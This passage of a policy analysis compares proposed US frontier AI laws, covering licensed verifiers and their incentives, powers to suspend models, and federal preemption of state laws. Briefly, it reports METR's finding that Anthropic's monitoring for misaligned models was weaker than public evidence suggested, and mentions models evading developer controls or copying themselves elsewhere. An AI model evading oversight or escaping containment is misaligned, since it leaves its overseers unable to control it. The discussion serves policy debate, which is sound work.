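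Even with payment by results banned, verifiers have a financial reason to please developers. A developer cannot pay more for a favourable report, but it can hire another verifier after an unfavourable one. Very few companies are large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, so losing one client could cost a verifier a large part of its income.

Suppose a verifier has three clients that each pay $20 million a year, and it expects to keep them for five years. If it writes an honest but harsh report about one of them, there is an even chance that the client will leave, which makes the expected loss $50 million in revenue. The verifier would lose nothing by writing a lenient report unless somebody found out, and perhaps not even then, if its other clients also like lenient reports.

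Licensing changes this calculation because a verifier that lost its licence for leniency would lose all three clients, worth $300 million. The verifier would then be better off being honest if the chance of getting caught were above one in six. A regulator that waited for a catastrophe to expose bad verifiers would catch leniency far less often than that. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. If she checked one report in five and the checks always caught leniency, the verifier in this example would be better off being honest.

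The bill also gives verifiers an incentive to warn of problems. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would owe the victims nothing, so discouraging carelessness would depend almost entirely on the regulator's willingness to take licences away.

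The bill requires every verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry. Conflict-of-interest rules could stop verifiers from owning shares in AI companies or selling them other services, which would give verifiers more business to fear losing. But the rules cannot make verifiers financially independent of the industry while developers pay their fees. The bill's drafters seem to have recognised this problem, because the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers were really independent.

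If the government assigned the verifiers, a developer could no longer punish an honest one by switching to another. In the example, the verifier would no longer lose $50 million by being honest, and even a small chance of discovery would make leniency not worth the risk. But an official could then assign a hostile verifier to a company the administration disliked. Choosing licensed verifiers by lot and paying them from a common levy would reduce both dangers. Illinois, the two House texts and Anthropic's draft all let the developer choose.

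King, the Foundation for American Innovation fellow who wrote its commentary on the FRONTIER Act, favours licensed verifiers over technical standards written into law because verifiers can change their methods as AI changes. The bill supports this by letting the Under Secretary revoke a licence when technology has made a verifier's methods obsolete, though someone in government would have to know enough to notice.

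The system would also start slowly. Even if the Under Secretary finished the licensing rules on time and licensed a verifier the same day, developers would have another year to hire one. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first contracts would be due at the end of June 2028 and the first reports might not arrive until that December. ARI expected the market to take years to develop.

### What METR found at Anthropic

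On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims it had not intended) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

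METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic that the risk is low also matters. Working safeguards may keep the risk low as models improve, but an argument that relies on the models' limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model.

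An annual audit under the FRONTIER Act might have missed all this, because Anthropic could have kept every promise in its framework and still had weak monitoring. A verifier under the same bill would have had to report the weakness to the Under Secretary and recommend a remedy. The 72-hour warning to government in Anthropic's own draft bill would not have applied, since METR found no imminent danger. No state or federal law in force required Anthropic to show METR the withheld examples.

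### The audit provisions side by side

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act because only a summary of Representative Trahan's November revision has appeared so far. In each case the developer chooses the auditor.

| Text | Who may audit | What discourages a lenient audit |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Anyone with "demonstrated competence" | Possible lawsuits after a disaster |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Organisations licensed under rules written by CAISI | Loss of licence; CAISI's conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements |
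| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Anyone with demonstrated competence, including access to experts in frontier model safety | No payment by results; no financial interest between the two sides |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier | Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Loss of licence; extra assessments ordered by the Under Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves | No payment by results |

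The Great American AI Act draft would have turned CAISI into a regulator with $100 million a year. Bullock thought this could produce a working audit system if the Commerce Department took the job seriously. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary would write the rules instead.

Anthropic's draft comes closest to the Illinois model. As Hashim describes it, the government would not set standards for evaluators or license them, and the Commerce Department could not introduce standards later. Bullock therefore repeated his warning about Illinois, predicting "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The prediction applies more strongly to Anthropic's draft than to Illinois, because the federal government has the capacity to license evaluators and the draft would prevent it.

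### Suspending a model under the FRONTIER Act

A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. The Secretary's order could cover training and internal use as well as sales. A partial order could, for example, bar certain customers or allow the model to run only with a particular safeguard.

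An order would take effect as soon as the Secretary served it on the company. As the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains it, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, so a model could be out of use for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding to renew the order.

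The company could ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

The Secretary's power may be wider than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, these definitions cover a present risk even if the disaster itself is not close. A model that could already help a novice make a biological weapon might qualify even if nobody was known to be planning an attack. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean more than this, and a court would have to decide.

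The power also depends heavily on one person. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule her, and would not have to act on a verifier's referral. Bullock noted in July that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. A Secretary who did not believe in catastrophic risk might never use the power, and one with a grudge against a company might use it too readily.

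If a verifier found a developer's precautions inadequate but saw no imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could not suspend the model, and the bill has no other clear means of making the developer fix them. The final text of SB 1047 allowed injunctions, which could have covered such a case.

### The Senate talks

Three senators have discussed a plan that might fill this gap. They are Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

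If the final bill penalized breaches, a duty of care could apply to a careless developer before any danger was imminent. Klobuchar also wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Officials would then rely less on auditors chosen by the developers. But the senators were still discussing how much power the government would have. Newsquawk (2026), citing sources who spoke to Punchbowl, reported that the three were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

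Neither this plan nor the SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November, has been published as a bill yet. How useful any blocking power is will depend on details such as who has to prove what and whether the model keeps running in the meantime.

| Text | Who can stop a model | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | A judge, at the attorney general's request | When the judge grants an injunction |
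| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce | When the company receives the order |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | The federal government | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | When the court grants the order |

### What Anthropic's draft would allow

In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, Anthropic proposed that legislators mandate independent evaluation and give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous models. According to Quartz, the rules would have applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research. The test for blocking a model would have been a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic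 wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

After *Politico* published the October draft, an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the blocking power had narrowed. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

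Anthropic took the numbers from California law, which uses them only to define the risks a developer must assess. The draft would use them to limit when the government could act, and would also require the risk to be imminent.

The list of causes is also shorter than in the FRONTIER Act, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Commerce could not use this power to block a model that gave a terrorist group working instructions for a nerve gas, however many people were in danger, unless the case also involved one of the three listed causes. Anthropic's June framework named AI that automates AI research as a fourth catastrophic risk. The October draft has provisions on that risk but does not include it among the grounds for blocking a model.

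Blocking a model would take several steps. First, an evaluator would have to find an imminent risk and report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the verifier determines that the risk exists. If an evaluator found the danger in the first week of an eight-week assessment, Anthropic's deadline would fall about seven weeks after the FRONTIER Act's, though a responsible evaluator would presumably report it sooner.

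Commerce would then have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, although judges often give some weight to a specialist agency's view of technical facts. A judge with no training in AI would have to choose between the government's experts and the developer's, who would know the model far better. If the judge could not tell who was right, Commerce would probably lose, because it would be the party asking for the order.

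The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Suppose a 90-day block would cost $3 billion, and the model had a 2 percent chance of contributing to a $400 billion catastrophe in that time. The expected damage would be $8 billion, so a court that compared the two would block the model. A court that considered only the harms listed in the draft would count only the $3 billion.

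A judge might well consider the danger anyway, having already had to find an imminent risk. But a company's lawyers could cite an explicit instruction to consider its losses, while the government's lawyers would have to argue that an instruction to consider the danger was implied.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* that the draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Anthropic says the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. Both statements can be true only if the draft doesn't count restrictions under those powers as suspensions. According to Hashim, the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which is why Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to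 stop than under existing law.

### The argument over speed and abuse

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a post on X, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see how the June framework might look as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces or chemicals, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

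Anthropic had reason to worry that officials might abuse a power to suspend models. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force the company to withdraw its most advanced models. Bullock, one of the draft's critics, had complained that the government used powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. Requiring a court's approval would make it much harder for an official to suspend a model out of spite, or to threaten suspension to win some other concession.

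Mowshowitz acknowledged that the power could be abused, especially through threats, but still thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first. He argued that the comparison with workplace safety supports the critics, because American workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. He also considered AI a worse case than workplaces or chemicals because some AI disasters would be irreversible. A company that wrongly loses a model for six weeks can get it back, but nobody can reverse a pandemic or regain control of a model that has copied itself elsewhere. He therefore wanted the government to be able to suspend a model first and argue about it afterwards.

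That argument is convincing when the evidence of danger is good. It is weaker when officials act on a suspicion, because a suspension also harms those who rely on the model, such as hospitals or security teams. The FRONTIER Act offers a reasonable compromise. It lets the Secretary act at once, but limits the first order to 45 days and makes the government justify the order at a hearing. Anthropic could have proposed stronger protections against abuse, such as a shorter first order or a hearing within days, without making Commerce win in court before it could stop a dangerous model.

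Mowshowitz also argued that the evaluator a company chose would probably be the government's only source of information from inside that company. If competition had made evaluators lenient, Commerce might never learn of a danger. Even if it did, it might have little evidence to show a judge, who would owe it no deference.

Cimino partly accepted the criticism of the harm thresholds, writing that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He also said Anthropic would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut a model down. State standards might ease the problem of lenient evaluators, but they would not help Commerce persuade a federal court.

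Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by setting good rules on company security and by addressing containment failures and the risks of AI that automates AI research. The containment rules address the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face hack, and Congress could add them to the FRONTIER Act without adopting Anthropic's court procedure.

In October, Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws. On 7 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the draft, that his team had gone further than intended by writing a complete document, and that the wording on state laws was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, which reported these remarks, mentions no revised draft. Amodei added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. If that position is still the June framework,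 the company supports a much stronger power to block models than the one in the draft its staff gave to Congress.

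## Giving up state laws for a federal one

The main federal bills would grant powers that no state law does, such as licensing auditors and suspending a model, but most would also preempt, or displace, some state laws. Federal law already overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, or set a federal floor, a minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in force. Safety advocates therefore have to decide how many current and future state laws they would give up for a particular set of federal duties.

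### The case for one federal rule

A company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's rule about training affects users in all the others. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that when Congress dealt with earlier technologies, it usually preempted state laws for one of three reasons: conflicting laws were fragmenting a national industry, one state was setting policy for the whole country, or the subject needed federal expertise. They thought the case for federal regulation of AI was strongest for model development.

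Food labelling is an encouraging precedent for a deal. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own labelling bills, and manufacturers asked Congress for a single national rule. Congress wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change. Manufacturers accepted them because they were more afraid of having to print dozens of different labels.

The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte gives the same reason for the FRONTIER Act, which it says would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". So far the patchwork in frontier safety is mild, because California, New York and Illinois have similar transparency rules. Where deadlines differ, a developer can usually comply with every state's rules by meeting the shortest. Extra paperwork is a small cost for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A real conflict would arise if, say, one state required developers to publish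 test results that another required them to keep secret. In 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins called the threat of conflicting laws on model development "plausible, but unrealized".

Audits are harder to duplicate safely. If ten states each required their own auditor to have access to a model's weights, ten organisations could leak them. This risk is a better argument for a single national system than the cost of paperwork.

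Expertise is also a strong reason for a federal law. Bullock expects that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security, the federal government will have to do most of the regulating, because it has far more staff, money and legal authority than any state. It cannot build a competent regulator in a few months, so he wants it to start now. But Congress could build that regulator and leave every state law in place, so only the need for uniformity is a reason to stop states from adding to the federal law.

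### The case for keeping state laws

Three states have passed frontier safety laws, but Congress has not. States have also acted on other AI risks. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* counts nearly 100 AI measures across 38 states. If a federal law preempted state laws and turned out to be too weak, states could not make up for it, and Congress might take years to fix it.

Future state laws may matter more than existing ones. Bullock considers the three frontier laws a foundation and expects states to pass bills from 2027 to 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. Comparing a federal bill only with today's state laws therefore understates what advocates would give up.

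Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, made the same complaint in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. She added that the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". That last claim is unfair to the draft's frontier provisions, which included licensed auditors and daily fines, but it is fairer from the perspective of someone who mainly cares about child safety, which the draft did little to address.

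Advocates were wary of preemption partly because of how it was first proposed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing almost any state law that regulated AI, with no federal rules to replace those laws. Supporters cut the ban to five years and added exceptions, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again in November through the annual defence bill and failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order could not repeal state laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens".

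### What "specifically regulating" would have covered

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft from June, was the first of the year's main federal texts to offer substantial duties on frontier AI in exchange for preempting state laws. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

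The draft defined development as what a developer does, or directs others to do, before deploying a model. This included choosing the training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it met the safety thresholds for release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws, remedies under state common law (law made by judges, such as negligence), and laws about what happens at or after deployment, including distribution and use.

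The clause covered "any" model, however small, but some commentators thought it would displace only the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and later laws of the same kind. The draft's findings give this narrow reading a little support, because they describe the purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development. The sponsors did not adopt this reading. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists among the preempted laws California's AB 2013, which requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data.

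No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so Bullock compared it with phrases that courts have already interpreted. Some federal statutes displace any state law "relating to" a subject, which can cover laws with only a loose connection to it. The federal law on spam email displaces a state law only if that law "expressly regulates" the subject, so a judge mainly has to read the state law's wording. Bullock placed the June clause between these two phrases and thought courts would probably look at a state law's practical effect as well as its wording.

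His main precedent was the Supreme Court case *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, so California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The court struck down the ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If the ban had stood, a state could have imposed any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that disobeyed. By the same reasoning, a state could not have avoided the June clause by banning the sale of models whose developers had skipped a safety test during training.

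The table shows how much depended on the reading. The broad column mostly follows Bullock's analysis.

| State law | Narrow reading: frontier safety laws only | Broad reading: laws that in effect regulate development |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Displaced | Displaced |
| Texas's TRAIGA, where it bans developing certain abusive systems | Kept | Displaced |
| California's AB 2013, on training data | Kept | Displaced |
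| California's SB 942, on marking AI-generated media | Kept | Partly displaced, according to Trahan's office |
| Colorado's SB 189, which replaced its law on algorithmic bias | Kept | Displaced |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act | Kept | Uncertain |
| Ordinary product liability and civil rights law | Kept | Kept |

### A Texas law as an example

Texas's TRAIGA bans building or distributing AI systems that are meant to generate child sexual abuse images or illegal deepfakes. It also bans building or distributing systems that describe sexual conduct while impersonating a child.

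Suppose Texas learns that a small company is fine-tuning a chatbot to impersonate a child in sexual conversations, and the chatbot has not yet been released. Under the narrow reading of the June draft, TRAIGA is not a frontier safety law, so the state could act immediately.

Under the broad reading, Texas could not use its ban on development, because the company is choosing fine-tuning objectives, which the draft listed as part of development. The ban names development explicitly, so it would probably be displaced even under the stricter test in the spam law. The exception for laws of general applicability would not apply, because the ban singles out AI. Texas would have to wait until the company released the chatbot and then use the state's ban on distribution, which the draft's exception for post-deployment activities would probably protect. The draft's frontier duties would not cover the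 company, since a small company fine-tuning a chatbot uses far fewer than 10^26 operations.

Trahan's office listed laws on child sexual abuse material among those the draft would preserve. That is true of ordinary laws against possessing or selling such images, but not of a ban on building an AI system to produce them.

An exception for general laws may also protect less than it appears to. Just Security describes how AI companies first argue that existing law makes AI laws unnecessary, and then argue in court that existing law does not apply to them. In lawsuits over suicides and violence involving chatbots, developers have said that a chatbot is a service, so product liability law does not cover it. They have also denied owing a duty of care to users who treat a chatbot as a therapist. If the courts agree, a state will need a law that mentions AI, and the exception does not protect such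 laws.

Idaho's chatbot law is a harder case because it regulates operators rather than developers. If an operator can comply by adding a filter or checking users' ages, the law regulates deployment and survives preemption. If the operator can comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law like California's meat ban. The answer could change as filters improve. Some AI systems may also soon adjust their own weights during use, which would make it even harder to separate development from deployment.

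### How the sponsors defended the draft

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws. The sponsors used the word to mean that Congress would apply similar duties nationwide and let state attorneys general help enforce them. The office argued that having several enforcers would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". Roll Call pointed out that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

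State attorneys general would have had to defer to the US Attorney General, however. Under the draft's audit section, a state could not sue a company that the US Attorney General was already suing for the same violation. If the state sued first, its case would be put on hold once the US Attorney General sued. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it first and settle on easy terms. The audit section of the FRONTIER Act has the same rules.

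The office also compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act. When Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution in 1967, it allowed California to seek permission to keep its own, and carmakers adapted to two standards. The June draft offered no state a similar exception, which makes the comparison awkward for the sponsors.

Federalizing SB 53 could have weakened its whistleblower protections. Bullock found that the draft protected only people who reported a violation of federal law. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a serious catastrophic danger even if their employer has broken no law.

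The sponsors responded to the fear of a permanent ceiling with the three-year limit, which their office said would force Congress "to remain engaged". But the section on licensed auditors would have expired on the same day. If Congress had done nothing, states would have regained their powers and the federal audits would have ended. If the audit system had taken 18 months to set up, it would have run for only half the time that states could not legislate.

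### What the FRONTIER Act changed

The FRONTIER Act replaced the ban on state laws about AI development with a narrower ban covering three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that this "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". Advocates call this one-to-one preemption. The bill also protects state laws on harm to minors, how businesses and individuals use AI, and what state governments buy.

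The Texas and Idaho laws would almost certainly survive under this version. So would SB 53's whistleblower protections, because the bill has no whistleblower rules and does not list the subject. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because its preemption clause was too broad. The group now supports the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*.

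The narrower list may also leave states free to pass the strictest kind of safety law. A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025, does not require disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report, so the clause as worded would not block it. Developers would argue that the federal emergency power preempts such a ban, and a court would have to decide.

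The U.S. House of Representatives text forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" in the three subjects, but it does not define "new". California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they have applied since January 2026. But the sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. The ban on enforcing laws, as well as adopting them, also suggests that the sponsors had existing laws in mind.

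If the sponsors' reading is right, the bill would create a period with neither state nor federal rules, because preemption would begin as soon as it became law and its own duties would start later. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the day New York's RAISE Act takes effect, California and New York would immediately lose the power to require safety frameworks. The Commerce Department would have until 30 June to set minimum requirements for federal frameworks. Developers would not have to publish those frameworks until 1 January 2028, and independent verification would start even later. During 2027, a developer could break the promises in its framework without risking a fine under either state's law.

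Adding a sentence to the bill that postpones preemption until each federal duty applies would close the gap. AVERI asked for this change but otherwise praised the bill in *What They're Saying*, published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

The bill would also stop states from regulating companies that it does not regulate. Its duties apply to developers of frontier models, but the preemption clause covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. Suppose that in 2029 better methods let a company train a model as dangerous as today's best with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the federal threshold. The company would have no federal duties, and no state could newly require it to disclose how it handles catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not fix this, because it would have the power to raise the threshold but not to lower it.

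The clause on incident reporting is broader than the other two because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without saying that they must be catastrophic. If a state required the developer of a diagnostic model to report cancers the model had missed, the developer could argue that federal law displaced the requirement. This may be one of the drafting problems ARI had in mind when it warned that the bill could reach laws protecting patients and consumers. A judge might read the clause more narrowly because its heading refers to frontier AI, but adding the word "catastrophic" would be safer.

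Preemption also appears outside the clause on state laws, because the bill's protection of licensed verifiers from lawsuits extends to claims under state law.

The FRONTIER Act dropped the three-year limit. A permanent clause is less worrying when it covers only three subjects, but it makes mistakes in the bill much harder to correct. States would get their powers back only if Congress passed another law.

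### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's October draft went further in one respect by limiting the power of state legislatures and courts to suspend a dangerous model. The June draft had explicitly preserved remedies under state common law, which can include a judge's order to stop a dangerous activity. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency power exclusive among federal officials but does not mention state judges. Under Anthropic's October draft, if the Commerce Department chose not to ask a federal court to block a model, a state could not ask its own courts to block it.

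Anthropic has promised to revise the wording on state laws, but the changes it has described would not clearly let a state order a shutdown.

### The price of a deal

Anton Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued before any of these bills appeared that safety advocates should accept fairly broad preemption while they still had something to bargain with. He expected voters to become more worried about AI, but mainly about its effects on jobs and children. The groups that had joined safety advocates to defeat the moratorium would then have little reason to fight for rules on frontier models. In a larger bill, those rules would be the easiest part to cut, especially since the industry had a $100 million campaign fund.

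Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* proposed "narrow and strong" federal rules for frontier AI. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety and on some other subjects likely to produce a burdensome patchwork. Leicht thought that copying SB 53 into federal law would not be enough, and that advocates should get at least a fairly light system of testing before release or some basic regulation of the companies themselves.

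Charlie Bullock opposes that trade. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) argued that Congress should preempt one narrow subject at a time, after it has decided how to regulate that subject. His evidence from older technologies includes the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which displaced state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left alone state laws on damaged luggage and airport zoning. A few years after the first aeroplane flew, nobody could have settled who should control airport noise, because modern airports did not exist. He suggested that even three years of preemption might be too long for AI and that two might be better, since the public had not yet seen ChatGPT three years before he wrote.

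Bullock's approach also avoids a fight with potential allies. Trading away child safety laws for frontier rules would turn child safety groups against the bill, and those groups have more political influence than frontier safety advocates. Leicht knew a deal would strain the coalition, but thought the coalition would not get frontier rules passed anyway.

Events in 2026 have partly favoured Bullock. Leicht saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become a bigger political issue. Then in April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to Bullock, this changed the debate inside the Trump administration, and Trahan cited it as a reason to support federal legislation. Within seven weeks of critics attacking the June draft, its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause. Holding out therefore won better terms, at least in the bill's text. But Congress still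 hasn't passed a deal, as Leicht feared. He called the FRONTIER Act "actually worth going for".

ARI would make preemption conditional on everything else in the bill. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets six minimum requirements:

- developers do not set the safety standards alone
- the standards are mandatory, and government has the final say over them
- models pass a substantive evaluation before release
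- a clear procedure exists for blocking or pausing dangerous models
- independent checks confirm compliance, with government doing the checking until a private market is ready
- preemption covers only the specific functions that Congress has taken over

ARI would not let a bill that fails any of its first five conditions displace any state law on frontier AI. It also insists that following federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. The FRONTIER Act would fail ARI's conditions because it relies on private verifiers from the start, without interim government checks.

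Other advocates would accept less, but most of their demands fall under four conditions. The first is one-to-one preemption, which means Congress can override only the state laws it replaces. The second is an expiry date, which limits the damage if the federal law works poorly. The third is a delay in preemption until federal duties apply, so that companies are never free of both state and federal rules. The fourth is a power to update the standards, which matters more once states can no longer update them.

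| Condition | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one preemption | No: any law specifically regulating the development of any model | Mostly: three subjects, but including models that the act does not regulate |
| Expiry date | Three years after enactment | None |
| No gap before federal rules | No: preemption starts at once | No: preemption starts at once |
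| Power to update standards | Commerce could write rules on the quality of frameworks and model cards | Commerce reviews framework rules every year, but can only raise the size thresholds |

The conditions can partly substitute for one another. An expiry date matters less for a narrow clause than for a broad one, as long as regulators can keep the federal standards up to date. Nothing else in the table makes up for the gap at the start, which is also the easiest fault to correct.

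### The switch to a federal floor

In the updated FRONTIER Act that Trahan summarised on 19 November, the federal rules became a minimum, so states could keep stricter laws and pass new ones. That would meet the demand in the September letter to Senate leaders that states remain free to exceed federal requirements, and make most of the four conditions unnecessary. State laws would still be in force, so there would be no gap to close and no preemption that needed to expire. If the federal thresholds became outdated, a state could regulate the models they missed.

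But a floor gives developers new federal duties without relieving them of any state ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than it fears a single federal one. A company in that position might support a strict federal standard that replaces state rules, but it has less reason to support one that adds to them. Republican votes could be harder to get too. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption before Trahan agreed to work with him.

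Congress could still reduce the number of overlapping rules developers face without limiting what every state can require. It could let states with frontier laws keep them and stop other states from adding different ones, much as it did with California's vehicle rules in 1967. Or it could suspend a state duty only while an equally strict federal duty was in force. The public would not lose a protection before its replacement had started to work.

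## What industry, civil liberties groups and legislators object to

Legislators can meet an objection to a clause by rewriting it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, for example, won over Public Knowledge by narrowing the bill's preemption provision. But many of SB 1047's industry critics opposed regulating AI models at all, so no amendment could have satisfied them.

### Cost and delay

In August 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's lead in AI. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected more specifically that the bill's "limited duty exemption" would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The complaint was fair, because no developer can promise that. By the end of August the bill no longer contained the exemption and required developers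 only to take reasonable care.

The industry coalition letter that CCIA published in September compared a developer to an engine maker who must pay for any harm the finished product causes, even if the engine worked properly. The comparison fits the final text badly, because under that text a developer was liable only for harm that its model had caused or materially enabled, and reasonable care was a defence. Courts can already hold engine makers liable in a similar way if a careless design contributes to a crash.

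Compliance costs are a smaller share of the computing bill for more expensive models. If tests and an audit cost $5 million, they would add 5 percent to the computing bill for the cheapest model SB 1047 covered, and half a percent for a model that cost $1 billion. Delay can cost far more. If a new model would earn $2 billion a year, each week of delay would cost about $38 million in sales.

Developers therefore have more reason to fight a rule that delays a release than one that adds paperwork, and later bills have mostly avoided such delays. California and New York require a model card at release, and the FRONTIER Act lets a developer release a model without its verifier's approval. Legislators have also cut the paperwork. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the legislature had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", and it listed the removal of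 the audit first among the changes.

The federal drafts brought back audits, and opponents objected again. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, thought going without auditors was riskier. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses Hedger's concern by letting developers keep sensitive documents on their own premises and limit copying. These provisions should satisfy companies worried about leaks, but not companies that don't want outsiders judging their precautions.

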